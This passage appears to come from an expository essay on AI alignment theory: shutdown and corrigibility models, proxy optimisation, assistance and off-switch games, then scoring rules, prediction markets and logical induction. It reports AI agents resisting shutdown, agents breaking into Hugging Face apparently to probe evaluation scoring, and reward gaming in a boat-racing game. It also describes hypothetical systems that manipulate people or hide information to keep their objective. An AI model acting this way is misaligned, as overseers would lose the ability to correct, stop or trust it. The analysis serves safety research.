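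The disagreement comes largely from the choice of goals. Gallow's random agent is as likely to care about how it reaches a result as about the result itself, whereas people usually build machines to deliver results. If a machine cares only about a distant result that more resources would improve, the models of Benson-Tilsen, Soares and Turner describe it better. But people choose the machine's goals and can include limits on time, methods and side effects. We can't work out how often they will succeed from models that assume random desires or random rewards.

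### Shutdown in practice and a proposed remedy

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that leading AI models sometimes resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) reports that the agents' stated reasons include giving priority to their task. The models may therefore be putting an unfinished task ahead of the instruction to stop, rather than acting on a general drive to survive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation's scoring system worked.

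If a machine's preferences give it a reason to resist shutdown, its designers can try to change those preferences. One way is to make the machine uncertain about its goal, so that it has a reason to defer to people. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) instead uses preferential gaps, which the completeness axiom rules out. It proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens from the start of the agent's operation until its shutdown. Such an agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

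Suppose the chess robot's owner may unplug it after 10 games or after 100. A POST robot prefers nine wins in 10 games to eight, and 90 wins in 100 games to 80. But it has no preference between any 10-game trajectory and any 100-game trajectory. Blocking the socket would make the longer trajectory more likely, which the robot does not value. If blocking the socket also means one fewer win at either length, the robot has a reason to leave the socket alone.

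If the robot were merely indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, an extra win in the short one would give it a reason to bring about its own shutdown. A gap avoids this, because the robot would still have no preference between the two trajectories even with the extra win.

Thornley adds conditions that extend POST to uncertain outcomes. The agent then maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried to train agents of this kind. Their reward function gives an agent less for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, so the agent does best by varying the length at random and performing well at each one. The agents learned to do both almost optimally in gridworlds, which are simple artificial worlds made of squares. No one has yet shown that the method works for a system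 that can understand and rewrite its own program.

Ignoring the chance of shutdown can make an agent less useful. Suppose the owner has a 95% chance of stopping the chess robot after 10 games and otherwise lets it play 100. A safe plan wins eight of the first 10 games and would win 80 of 100. An experimental plan wins only two of the first 10 but would win 90 of 100. A robot that gives equal weight to playing 10 games and playing 100 calculates an average of 44 wins for the safe plan and 46 for the experimental one, so it picks the experimental plan. With the real probabilities, the experimental plan averages 6.4 wins and the safe plan averages 11.6.

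A POST robot also has no reason of its own to give up even one win to prevent an accidental shutdown, so people may have to protect it from interruptions they don't want. POST does not remove the other drives. Among trajectories of the same length, the robot still prefers the one with more wins, so it has a reason to acquire computers and resist learning checkers.

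## Where the AI system's objective comes from

The chess robot's drives all follow from a utility function that somebody gave it. A designer can write the function in advance or have the machine learn it from a person. Both methods assume that a utility function can express what people want, which some researchers deny.

### Patching a fixed objective

In "Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good", Omohundro imagines that the chess robot has learned what money can buy and starts robbing people at cash machines. Its designer could add a term to its utility function that gives low utility whenever the robot is within 10 feet of a cash machine. Omohundro compares the effect to revulsion.

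Suppose the proceeds of a robbery are worth 60 units of chess utility and the penalty for robbing someone at the machine is 100. Robbing someone there has a utility of −40. But the robot can avoid the penalty by standing 11 feet away and robbing people as they leave. If this works five times in six and loses no utility when it fails, its expected utility is 50, so the robot still robs people, but a few feet farther from the machine.

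The designer might then add a rule that stealing money is wrong. The robot could steal something else, or get money in a way that the rule doesn't count as stealing. If the designer forbids taking things by force, the robot could hire people to do it. Each new rule makes one method less attractive, but money is still just as useful for chess, so the robot turns to the best remaining method. If the designer fails to foresee even one method, the robot can use it.

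Omohundro concludes that it is much easier to describe the behaviour we want than to anticipate all the behaviour we don't want. He suggests building systems whose values allow them to run only on particular hardware, for a set period, with a fixed budget of energy and other resources. A budget has an advantage over a list of forbidden acts because it limits the resources a system can use, however it obtained them. But such a system is less powerful because it cannot respond creatively to unexpected situations.

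### Optimising part of what people value

The chess robot's objective leaves out almost everything people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked whether an objective that included much more, but still not everything, would be safe. In their model, people value *L* attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot receives a proxy for people's true utility function, but the proxy covers only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step to maximize the proxy.

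Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. The example represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the four values' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The table follows one possible path, with hypothetical starting values and a minimum of 0 for each attribute.

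| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first, then falls below its starting value. The proxy rises throughout, so designers who watch only the proxy see steady progress.

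Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a quantity they call sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

Here s_i is the amount of the attribute, U is true utility and C measures the use of resources, so sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on that attribute. In this example it equals 1/(2 × s_i), which at the start is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity. Moving resources from diversity to revenue raises utility until both attributes reach 5, where their sensitivities are equal. Moving more resources after that lowers utility.

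They prove that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce a missing attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes. The minimum may be tolerable. But optimisation eventually pushes true utility below any given level if changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one missing attribute can fall low enough. This is true whichever attributes the proxy includes, as long as it omits at least one.

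Adding the missing attributes may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an agent that cares about all the attributes people care about. It finds conditions under which a proxy can still be catastrophic, meaning that the state ranked highest under the proxy is the one people rank lowest. An agent that optimises such a proxy weakly may end up in many different states, but as optimisation becomes stronger, it becomes almost certain to end up in the worst one.

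Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is for the robot to hold constant every attribute that the proxy omits, so that it can only improve the proxy in ways that also improve true utility. In the example, however, the robot could then achieve nothing, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units. It would also have to protect attributes that nobody had listed.

The other remedy is to let a person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This alone offers no guarantee, since a robot might destroy much of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. Combining the remedies works better. In each round, the robot trades the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive and leaves the others alone. In the example, it could first trade revenue against diversity until both reached 5, then do the same with engagement and well-being. This gives a true utility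 of 20, the highest possible.

For this to work, the person must know which attributes matter most at each stage, and the robot must not change the world faster than people can react. The robot must also let people change its objective, which a machine with a drive to preserve its utility function would resist.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Economists know this problem from contracts between people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to an employment contract. An ideal contract would state the employee's reward for every action in every possible situation, but real contracts leave gaps. For example, a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

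A reward function has similar gaps. OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets without finishing the race. Rewards and contracts have gaps for many of the same reasons. People cannot think of every situation, and covering more of them takes time and money. Some contract terms are useless because no court could check them, just as some rewards are useless because no known technique can teach them to a machine. People may also leave a contract incomplete on purpose and renegotiate it when they know more, as designers may plan to revise a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and want designers to look for the best incomplete objective.

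An employee has goals before signing a contract, whereas a machine gets its goals from its designer. Once the machine is running, it can still come into conflict with people if its objective differs from what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if it pursues its stated reward at people's expense, as the boat did. A strongly strategic system could also manipulate people or rewrite its own reward. If it expected people to revise its objective, it might withhold information to keep the old one.

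Economists have a solution for some conflicts between people. If an agent knows more about a project than the employer does, can afford to buy it and doesn't mind risk, the employer can sell the agent the project for a fixed sum. The agent then keeps all the returns, so it has a strong incentive to manage the project well. This would not help with the chess robot, because the robot would spend the returns on chess.

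Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see more promise in the way law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts. A buyer of peas doesn't have to write that the peas must be fit to eat, and an employer doesn't have to tell an employee not to rob anyone. The chess robot's objective has no such implied terms. They propose research into machines that can reproduce the reasoning people use to connect a contract to these outside norms.

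### Assistance games

A designer can also avoid giving the machine a fixed objective at all. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a single reward function, but only the person knows its parameters, written θ. These might describe the house the person wants to build or the tests that a computer program should pass. At every step *t*, both sides act, and both receive the same reward. Their joint aim is to maximise

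J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, h_t, m_t; θ)]

where s_t is the state of the world, h_t the person's action, m_t the machine's action and γ the discount rate. The machine starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching what the person does. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to work from 2014 and 2016. The 2016 version had the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", or CIRL.

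They contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI assistants. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A model can therefore gain by misleading the raters. In an assistance game, the machine gains nothing just by misleading the person, because its reward depends on what the person actually wants. The machine also has a reason to ask questions when the answers would help it choose better actions. Training on ratings of single answers tends to discourage such questions.

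### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this approach to study shutdown. A machine is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. It can act immediately and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's objective is to maximise the value to the person, but it has only a prior over *U*.

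Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. A person who is a perfect judge will allow the action when it is worth +10 and press the switch when it is worth −20, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 9. The machine does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it is fairly confident that its action is good.

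In general, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. For a perfect judge, π is 1 when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative. The formula then simplifies to the smaller of two amounts: the expected gain from good actions, here 9, and the expected loss from bad ones, here 2. Neither can be negative, so the machine never has a reason to disable the switch. If it thinks that the action might be good and might be bad, it has a positive reason to keep it. The missile battery waited for its radar reading for the same reason: free information cannot make a rational agent's expected result worse.

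The result depends on the person's choice being connected to *U*. If the switch worked at random, being switched off would give the machine no information about its action. Waiting would then never be better than choosing the better of acting and shutting down.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whatever the stakes. The value of waiting becomes

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

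This falls below 7 when *e* is greater than 2/11, or about 18%. A machine that estimates a higher error rate for the person will act without permission.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The person makes more mistakes when β is higher. In the example, the machine stops waiting when β exceeds about 7.5. At that point, the person blocks the good action 21% of the time but allows the harmful one only 6% of the time.

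Whether the machine defers also depends on how confident it is. Suppose it learns enough to reduce the chance of harm from 10% to 1%. Acting is now worth 9.7, and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e* with the flat error rate. The machine will then bypass anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. If it were certain that the action was good, it would wait only for a perfect judge. This can be desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the machine also defers less as it learns, which is safe only if what it has learned is true.

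Designers cannot solve this by keeping the machine as uncertain as possible, because in the paper's calculations a machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from. The model also treats the person's decision as the only source of information about *U*. If there were another source, the machine might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

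*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the machine estimates the person's utilities from what the person communicates. If the person is fully rational, the machine never disables the switch. Otherwise, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may disable it, as the 18% threshold shows.

### When the machine's model of the person is wrong

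These results assume that the machine's beliefs about the person's objective are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove the machine's reason to obey. In the paper's game, a machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the person and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which.

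One machine in ten has the wrong sign in its formula and calculates 2 + 52θ. It expects the risky option to be worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. There is a 5% chance that the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in that case reduces the average result by 2.5. The person gains at most 2 in every other case, so the game has a negative expected value whatever orders the person gives.

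Letting the person order a shutdown partway through makes no difference, because the faulty machine still expects to gain by continuing. Carey then tries several repairs:

- Hard-coding obedience: the person asks for the safe option and orders a shutdown if the machine starts on the risky one. Working machines produce 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. This fails if the faulty machine can take a route on which nobody can order it to shut down.
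- Paying the machine a large reward for shutting down: machines that work properly now want to shut down too, so they produce nothing.
- Paying it what it would have earned by continuing: a faulty machine accepts shutdown if avoiding the button has a small cost. If avoiding it brings a small benefit, perhaps because the machine can reuse the button's parts, it avoids the button and the losses return.

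Carey chose the numbers to make the failure clear, and a better-designed machine might allow for such an error. But it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which takes far too much computation. People need an off switch most when something else in the machine has gone wrong, so the switch should work even if part of the prior or reward function is wrong. Carey would prefer it to depend on something much smaller, such as one module that people have checked.

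*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a related impossibility result for agents that simply maximise expected reward. In its setting, the agent receives no reward for shutdown but a positive reward in states that people consider catastrophic.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. One is that the agent knows what the person has observed. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, examine the case where the person and the agent both have private information.

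In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the machine does not. The machine has obtained some code and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The person doesn't know this. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The table shows the value of running it in each case.

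| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits for permission, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected value is 1. They do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. Legacy code is worth 1 on average. Modern code is worth 2.5, because the person allows it only on version 2.0. The overall expected value rises to 1.75, so the machine should sometimes run the code without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

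Always waiting wastes the machine's information. If the machine could tell the person which kind of code it had, the person could approve only the two good combinations, which would give an expected value of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side has all of the other's information, it can make every decision. The cases in between follow no simple pattern. Giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often, and so can allowing limited communication. More information or communication never reduces the best result the two can achieve together, but it does not always make the switch more secure.

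Their model covers a single decision with a rational person whom the machine can consult without penalty, but it describes the situation that most worries safety researchers, where a machine has far more information than its users. An observer who sees a machine bypass its user can't easily tell whether it is using information the user lacks for the user's benefit or has an error like the one in Carey's game. People may therefore want a machine that always waits for its user, even if it is less useful.

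### An assistant that has to work out the goal

Most of these arguments use games with one or two decisions. Larger assistance games are difficult to solve because the machine has to plan while considering many possible goals and needs an accurate model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether larger games could be solved, using a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from blocks. A person wants to build a particular house, and the assistant doesn't know which one. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier studies had used fewer than 20. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect change subtracts 1.

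They first tried PPO, a widely used method that learns by trial and error. Early in training, the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were usually wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Their own method, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the rewards and what the person will do next, and a search procedure that compares possible actions using these predictions.

The table gives average results with a simulated person on houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

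| Assistant | Share of house completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero helped complete more of the house and saved the person about a fifth of the work. In a separate study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. The players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant and considerably more helpful than an AI assistant trained by imitation.

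Some of the system's behaviour shows how uncertainty about the goal can help. After watching a player outline the foundation of a house, it dug out the rest. Another time, it built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the system worked out the correct height and removed the others. A machine with a fixed objective would have had no reason to treat the broken block as information about what the player wanted.

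The experiment shows that a machine can learn to assist someone while considering an enormous number of goals. It does not test shutdown. The goals are also unusually simple in that a player has a definite house in mind, and anyone who knows the plan can count the wrong blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to extend the method to language models and programming assistants, whose users may not have a complete plan.

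### Do human values fit a utility function?

An assistance game assumes that the person already has θ and the machine must discover it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that human values have this form. They object both to how machines infer preferences from behaviour and to the idea that machines should aim to satisfy preferences.

To infer preferences, a machine needs a model of people's mistakes. Many AI researchers treat mistakes as random, as in the off-switch game. But people also err systematically, for example by misjudging very small probabilities or by responding to how a choice is worded. A machine that ignores this will read the errors as preferences. Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour does not solve the problem, because it cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to get what they want least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make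 sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A machine would then give more weight to a choice made after long thought than to a hasty one.

A better model of mistakes would not solve the problem of values that people cannot compare. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option, yet not value the two equally. No single utility function can represent this preferential gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people.

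Preferences also have reasons behind them, which a ranking leaves out. Suppose two people choose the same film, one because it is beautiful and the other because it is short. Their choices are identical, but a machine that knows only the choices cannot tell what either would like next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in three stages:

1. Evaluate: judge each option separately by each relevant value, such as freedom and security.
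2. Commensurate: combine these judgements into a ranking where possible, and leave some options unranked where it isn't.
3. Decide: choose an action using whatever ranking results.

The second stage can depend on the context, so the same person may form different preferences on different occasions. This makes the instruction to satisfy someone's preferences ambiguous. For example, a person might ask an assistant to block online games in the morning and to unblock them in the evening. Preferences can also change over time, and a machine may help to change them. If its objective is to satisfy whatever preferences people end up with, it can better achieve this by steering people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

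### Utility as an approximation

A defender of utility functions can accept much of this and reply that a model doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume only that a person acts approximately in line with a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe utility functions as "at best, *approximate*" representations of preferences, but they recognise that a compact formula is more practical than a complete list of someone's preferences between possible futures, which would take up an enormous amount of space and still give little guidance in a new situation. They also accept that learning a reward function may suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, such as building a house in Minecraft.

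The more strongly a machine optimises, the better its approximation of utility has to be. Following the recommendation system's proxy raised true utility from 16 to 20 at first, but continuing to follow it caused the damage. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* strengthens this concern, since a proxy can lead to catastrophe even when it includes every attribute people value. Approximate utility is therefore easier to defend for a machine that makes limited changes and is corrected often than for one that pursues the same function indefinitely.

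Some methods keep much of the mathematics but allow for gaps in a person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention one that gives each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. Suppose the person considering emigration values staying at between 5 and 7, moving at between 4 and 8, and a third country at between 1 and 3. The machine can reject the third country because its highest value is below the lowest value of the other options. The ranges for staying and moving overlap, so the machine should leave that choice to the person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also includes options that a person cannot compare in its version of the off-switch problem.

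### Norms for the machine's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different objective, arguing that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its social role. These would be criteria for doing the job well if the system has a narrow job, or a description of what makes a good assistant if it is a general one. In their view, everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards, and different systems could have different ones.

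This would address the cash machine example more directly than a list of penalties. A good assistant does not rob people to achieve its employer's goals, even if the employer would welcome the money. The proposal resembles Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's idea that machines should use outside norms to fill gaps in their instructions. It also gives the assistant that blocks online games something to consult besides the user's latest wish.

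However, developers still have to turn a standard into something they can use in training. If they express "be a good assistant" as a score and the machine maximises it, the score is another proxy. A robot that can get around the definition of stealing may also get around the definition of a good assistant. The role helps only if the machine can apply the standard to cases its developers did not foresee, and is guided by the standard's purpose when it does.

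Norms can also conflict, as when an assistant has to choose between being honest with one person and keeping another's secret. It then has to weigh the norms against each other, which may bring back the problem of comparing values. A clear attraction of a target based on preferences is that it lets people decide what is good for them. Standards set by others could override their decisions. Negotiating the standards is meant to prevent this, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) likewise turns to contractualism, the view that the right rules are those people could agree to. Any such agreement has to combine the values of people who want different things.

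## Building a shared model from many agents' beliefs

People who want different things can still benefit from agreeing on the facts. Before the two towns decide who should pay for a radar, both would like to know how likely an attack is. One town may know more about missile launches and the other about air defence, while an AI system may have read far more than either. But some contributors have a reason to exaggerate the danger, such as a company that sells radars. Economists usually address this by paying forecasters according to how accurate their forecasts turn out to be.

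### Paying for honest probabilities

A scoring rule is a formula that pays forecasters according to the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. Many simple formulas reward dishonesty. Suppose a town pays $100 times that probability. A forecaster who believes an attack has an 80% chance of happening expects 0.8 × $80 + 0.2 × $20, or $68, from reporting 80%, but $80 from reporting 100%.

The logarithmic scoring rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability instead. The proof that it rewards honesty takes two lines. A forecaster who believes *p* and reports *q* has an expected score E(q), with slope E′(q):

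E(q) = p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

E′(q) = p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q)

The slope is positive when *q* is below *p*, zero when they are equal, and negative when *q* is above *p*, so the honest report has the highest expected score. In the example, the expected score is −0.50 for reporting 80% and −0.64 for reporting 95%. Reporting 100% risks an infinite loss. These scores are never positive, but the town can add a fixed fee without changing which report is best.

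*A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) calls a scoring rule "proper" if it motivates truthful reporting. The Brier score is one such rule. It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score and that the report does not affect the event. A promised payment may not motivate an AI system. Zhou and Ackerman's models worked no harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Training the system on the score is more direct. Developers already do this when they train a language model to predict text, using the logarithmic rule to score the probability that the model gave to the word fragment that came next. This encourages the model to predict text accurately,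 including people's mistakes, so it does not guarantee honest answers about the world.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

Paying every forecaster separately is wasteful, because ten experts who report the same thing receive ten payments. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule pays only for changes to a shared forecast. A market maker, in this case a computer program, posts a probability that anyone may change. As *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains, a trader who changes it later receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one:

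profit = b × ln(new probability of what happened / old probability of what happened)

The number *b* sets the market's liquidity. The higher it is, the more money a trader needs to move the price.

Suppose *b* is 100, amounts are in dollars, and a trader moves the probability of an attack from 50% to 80%. If the attack comes, the trader earns 100 × ln(0.8/0.5), or 47.0. If it doesn't, the result is 100 × ln(0.2/0.5), a loss of 91.6. A trader who believes the probability is 80% therefore expects a profit of 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6, or 19.3. The same trader would expect 16.7 from stopping at 70% and 14.8 from going on to 90%.

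In practice, the trader buys shares that pay $1 if the attack comes. *LOPMM* (2026) gives the rule for charging them. If q_ω is the number of shares that traders hold in outcome ω, the market maker calculates

C(q) = b × ln(Σ exp(q_ω / b))

and charges the increase in C. Moving the price from 50 to 80 cents takes 138.6 shares, which cost 91.6 in total. If the attack comes, they pay 138.6, for the same profit of 47.0. Because the trader pays in advance, nobody has to collect the loss afterwards.

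A second trader, who believes 60%, moves the price down from 80% to 60%. That trader loses 28.8 if the attack comes and earns 69.3 if it doesn't. The sponsor who funds the market pays the two traders a net total of 18.2 if the attack comes and collects 22.3 from them otherwise. A single trader moving the price from 50% to 60% would produce the same amounts, because the sponsor pays only for the difference between the opening and closing prices, however many people trade.

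The closing price cannot exceed 100%, so the sponsor's maximum loss in a two-outcome market that opens at 50% is b × ln(2), or 69.3. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) derives the same bound. With *n* initially equally likely outcomes, the maximum loss is b × ln(n), or 230.3 for ten outcomes. The sponsor should expect to lose money if the traders know more than the opening price reflects. If the market closes at 80% and 80% is the correct probability, the sponsor's expected loss is 19.3, which equals the first trader's expected profit.

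### Thin markets and manipulation

An ordinary market needs buyers and sellers, and a question that interests few people may have neither. People may also refuse to trade because anyone willing to take the other side might know something they don't. In Hanson's design, the sponsor's subsidy gives people a reason to take part. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) points out that automated market makers also guarantee that traders can buy or sell at any time, even when few others are trading.

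The ability to trade does not make a price well informed. If the only trader has $10 to spend and *b* is 100, that trader can move the price from 50% to just 54.8%, whatever they know. With *b* at 10, reaching 80% costs only $9.16, but the next person can undo the change just as cheaply. A sponsor therefore has to choose *b* to suit the amount of money traders are likely to bring. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* shows that changing the formula cannot remove this trade-off, because among market makers with the same maximum loss, none is more liquid than another at every price.

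The forecasting site Manifold uses a different formula, which keeps the product of its reserves of "yes" and "no" shares constant. Suppose it starts with 100 of each, and a trader spends $50 on "yes". The site turns the $50 into 50 new shares of each kind, which brings both reserves to 150. It then gives the trader 83.3 "yes" shares, leaving 66.7 in the reserve, which returns the product to its original 10,000. The price of "yes" rises from 50% to 69.2%.

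A trader may also want to mislead people. Suppose the radar company believes that an attack has a 50% chance but pushes Hanson's market to 80% to frighten the towns into buying. The company expects to lose 22.3 on the trade, so the move makes sense if it expects to gain more than that from extra sales. Anyone who knows that 50% is right expects to earn the same 22.3 by moving the price back. Manipulation therefore attracts people who correct the price, if they notice, have better information and can afford to risk 47.0. A thin market may have no such person. Raising *b* to 1,000 increases the company's expected loss to 223, but it raises the sponsor's maximum loss to 693.

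A trader with no outside interest may still bluff, because the proof of honesty covers only one trade considered alone. If others treat the trader as an expert and follow a false move, the trader may earn more by correcting it later than the false move cost.

### Averaging forecasts

Without a market, a group can pool its members' probabilities with a formula, such as an average. If one forecaster gives an attack a 90% chance and another gives it 50%, the pooled probability is 70%.

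The alternative is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), here 9 and 1, and the log-odds are the logarithms of these numbers. Averaging the two logarithms is equivalent to taking the square root of the product of the odds, which gives √(9 × 1) = 3, or a probability of 75%.

The methods differ when new evidence arrives. Suppose both forecasters agree that a satellite picture is three times as likely if no attack is coming as if one is. Bayes' rule then divides any odds of an attack by three, so the forecasters' own probabilities fall to 75% and 25%. The group can either update its earlier pooled forecast or pool the members' updated forecasts.

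| Method | Pool before the picture | That pool after updating | Pool of the updated forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 70% | 43.8% | 50% |
| Average of log-odds | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Of the ways to average members' beliefs, only averaging their log-odds gives the same result whether they update on new evidence before or after averaging. If the members agree about the strength of the evidence, Bayes' rule adds the same amount to each member's log-odds, and so to the average. If they give some members more weight than others, the weights must add up to one.

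Averaging log-odds has its own faults. If one member answers 0%, the pooled probability is 0%, however confident the others are. When there are more than two outcomes, the method can also change a probability that everyone agrees on, because it takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two forecasters both give "no attack" a 50% chance. One gives an attack from the north 40% and an attack from the south 10%, and the other gives the reverse. The pooled probability of "no attack" is then 55.6%, whereas averaging the probabilities directly would keep it at 50%.

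Neither average accounts for how much evidence the members share. Suppose two forecasters each started with a 50% chance of an attack and now say 80%. If they read the same report, the pooled answer should be 80%. If they saw independent pieces of evidence, each four times as likely when an attack is coming, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. The group needs the reasons behind the forecasts to know which case applies. A group that averages its members' beliefs and preferences separately can also reject an option that every member prefers.

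### One reasoner's beliefs as a market

Prices can also describe a single machine's beliefs. As the example of the digits of π showed, a machine with limited computing power can always lose to a better-informed bookmaker. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, presents a method that sets a weaker standard.

In the logical induction model, a deductive process proves more mathematical statements each day. A reasoner posts a price for every statement, and a share pays $1 if the statement is true. A price of 75 cents on a given day means the reasoner gives the statement a 75% probability. A trader is a program that buys and sells shares based on the prices. It is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The reasoner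 meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose that each day the reasoner must price a share that pays $1 if a new, distant digit of π is even, and the proofs arrive later. About half of these statements turn out to be true, but the reasoner keeps charging 40 cents. A program that buys one share of each gains about 10 cents a day on average, so its total profit grows without limit. A reasoner that meets the criterion cannot keep making this mistake, so in the long run its prices must settle near 50 cents unless some efficient program can find a better pattern.

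The traders need not be real. The reasoner can simulate the trading programs, give each a limited budget, and look for prices at which their combined trades gain almost nothing. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the main theorem, that for any deductive process, a computable series of prices meets the criterion. It presents this as a partial solution.

The guarantee of consistency applies only in the limit. *Logical Induction* proves a theorem called limit coherence, which states that the prices eventually settle on values that obey the laws of probability. On any particular day, the prices may break those laws and allow a Dutch book, like the one on the horse race. The criterion would allow a trader to gain 10 cents a day for a million days, since $100,000 is still a finite gain, and it sets no date by which the mistakes must stop. A slower program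 with more computing power may also keep winning forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that a machine can improve its beliefs about facts it hasn't yet proved, without knowing every consequence of what it already believes. However, their theorem doesn't limit how wrong the machine could be at any given time, and the known method is far too slow for practical use.

### Shared structured models

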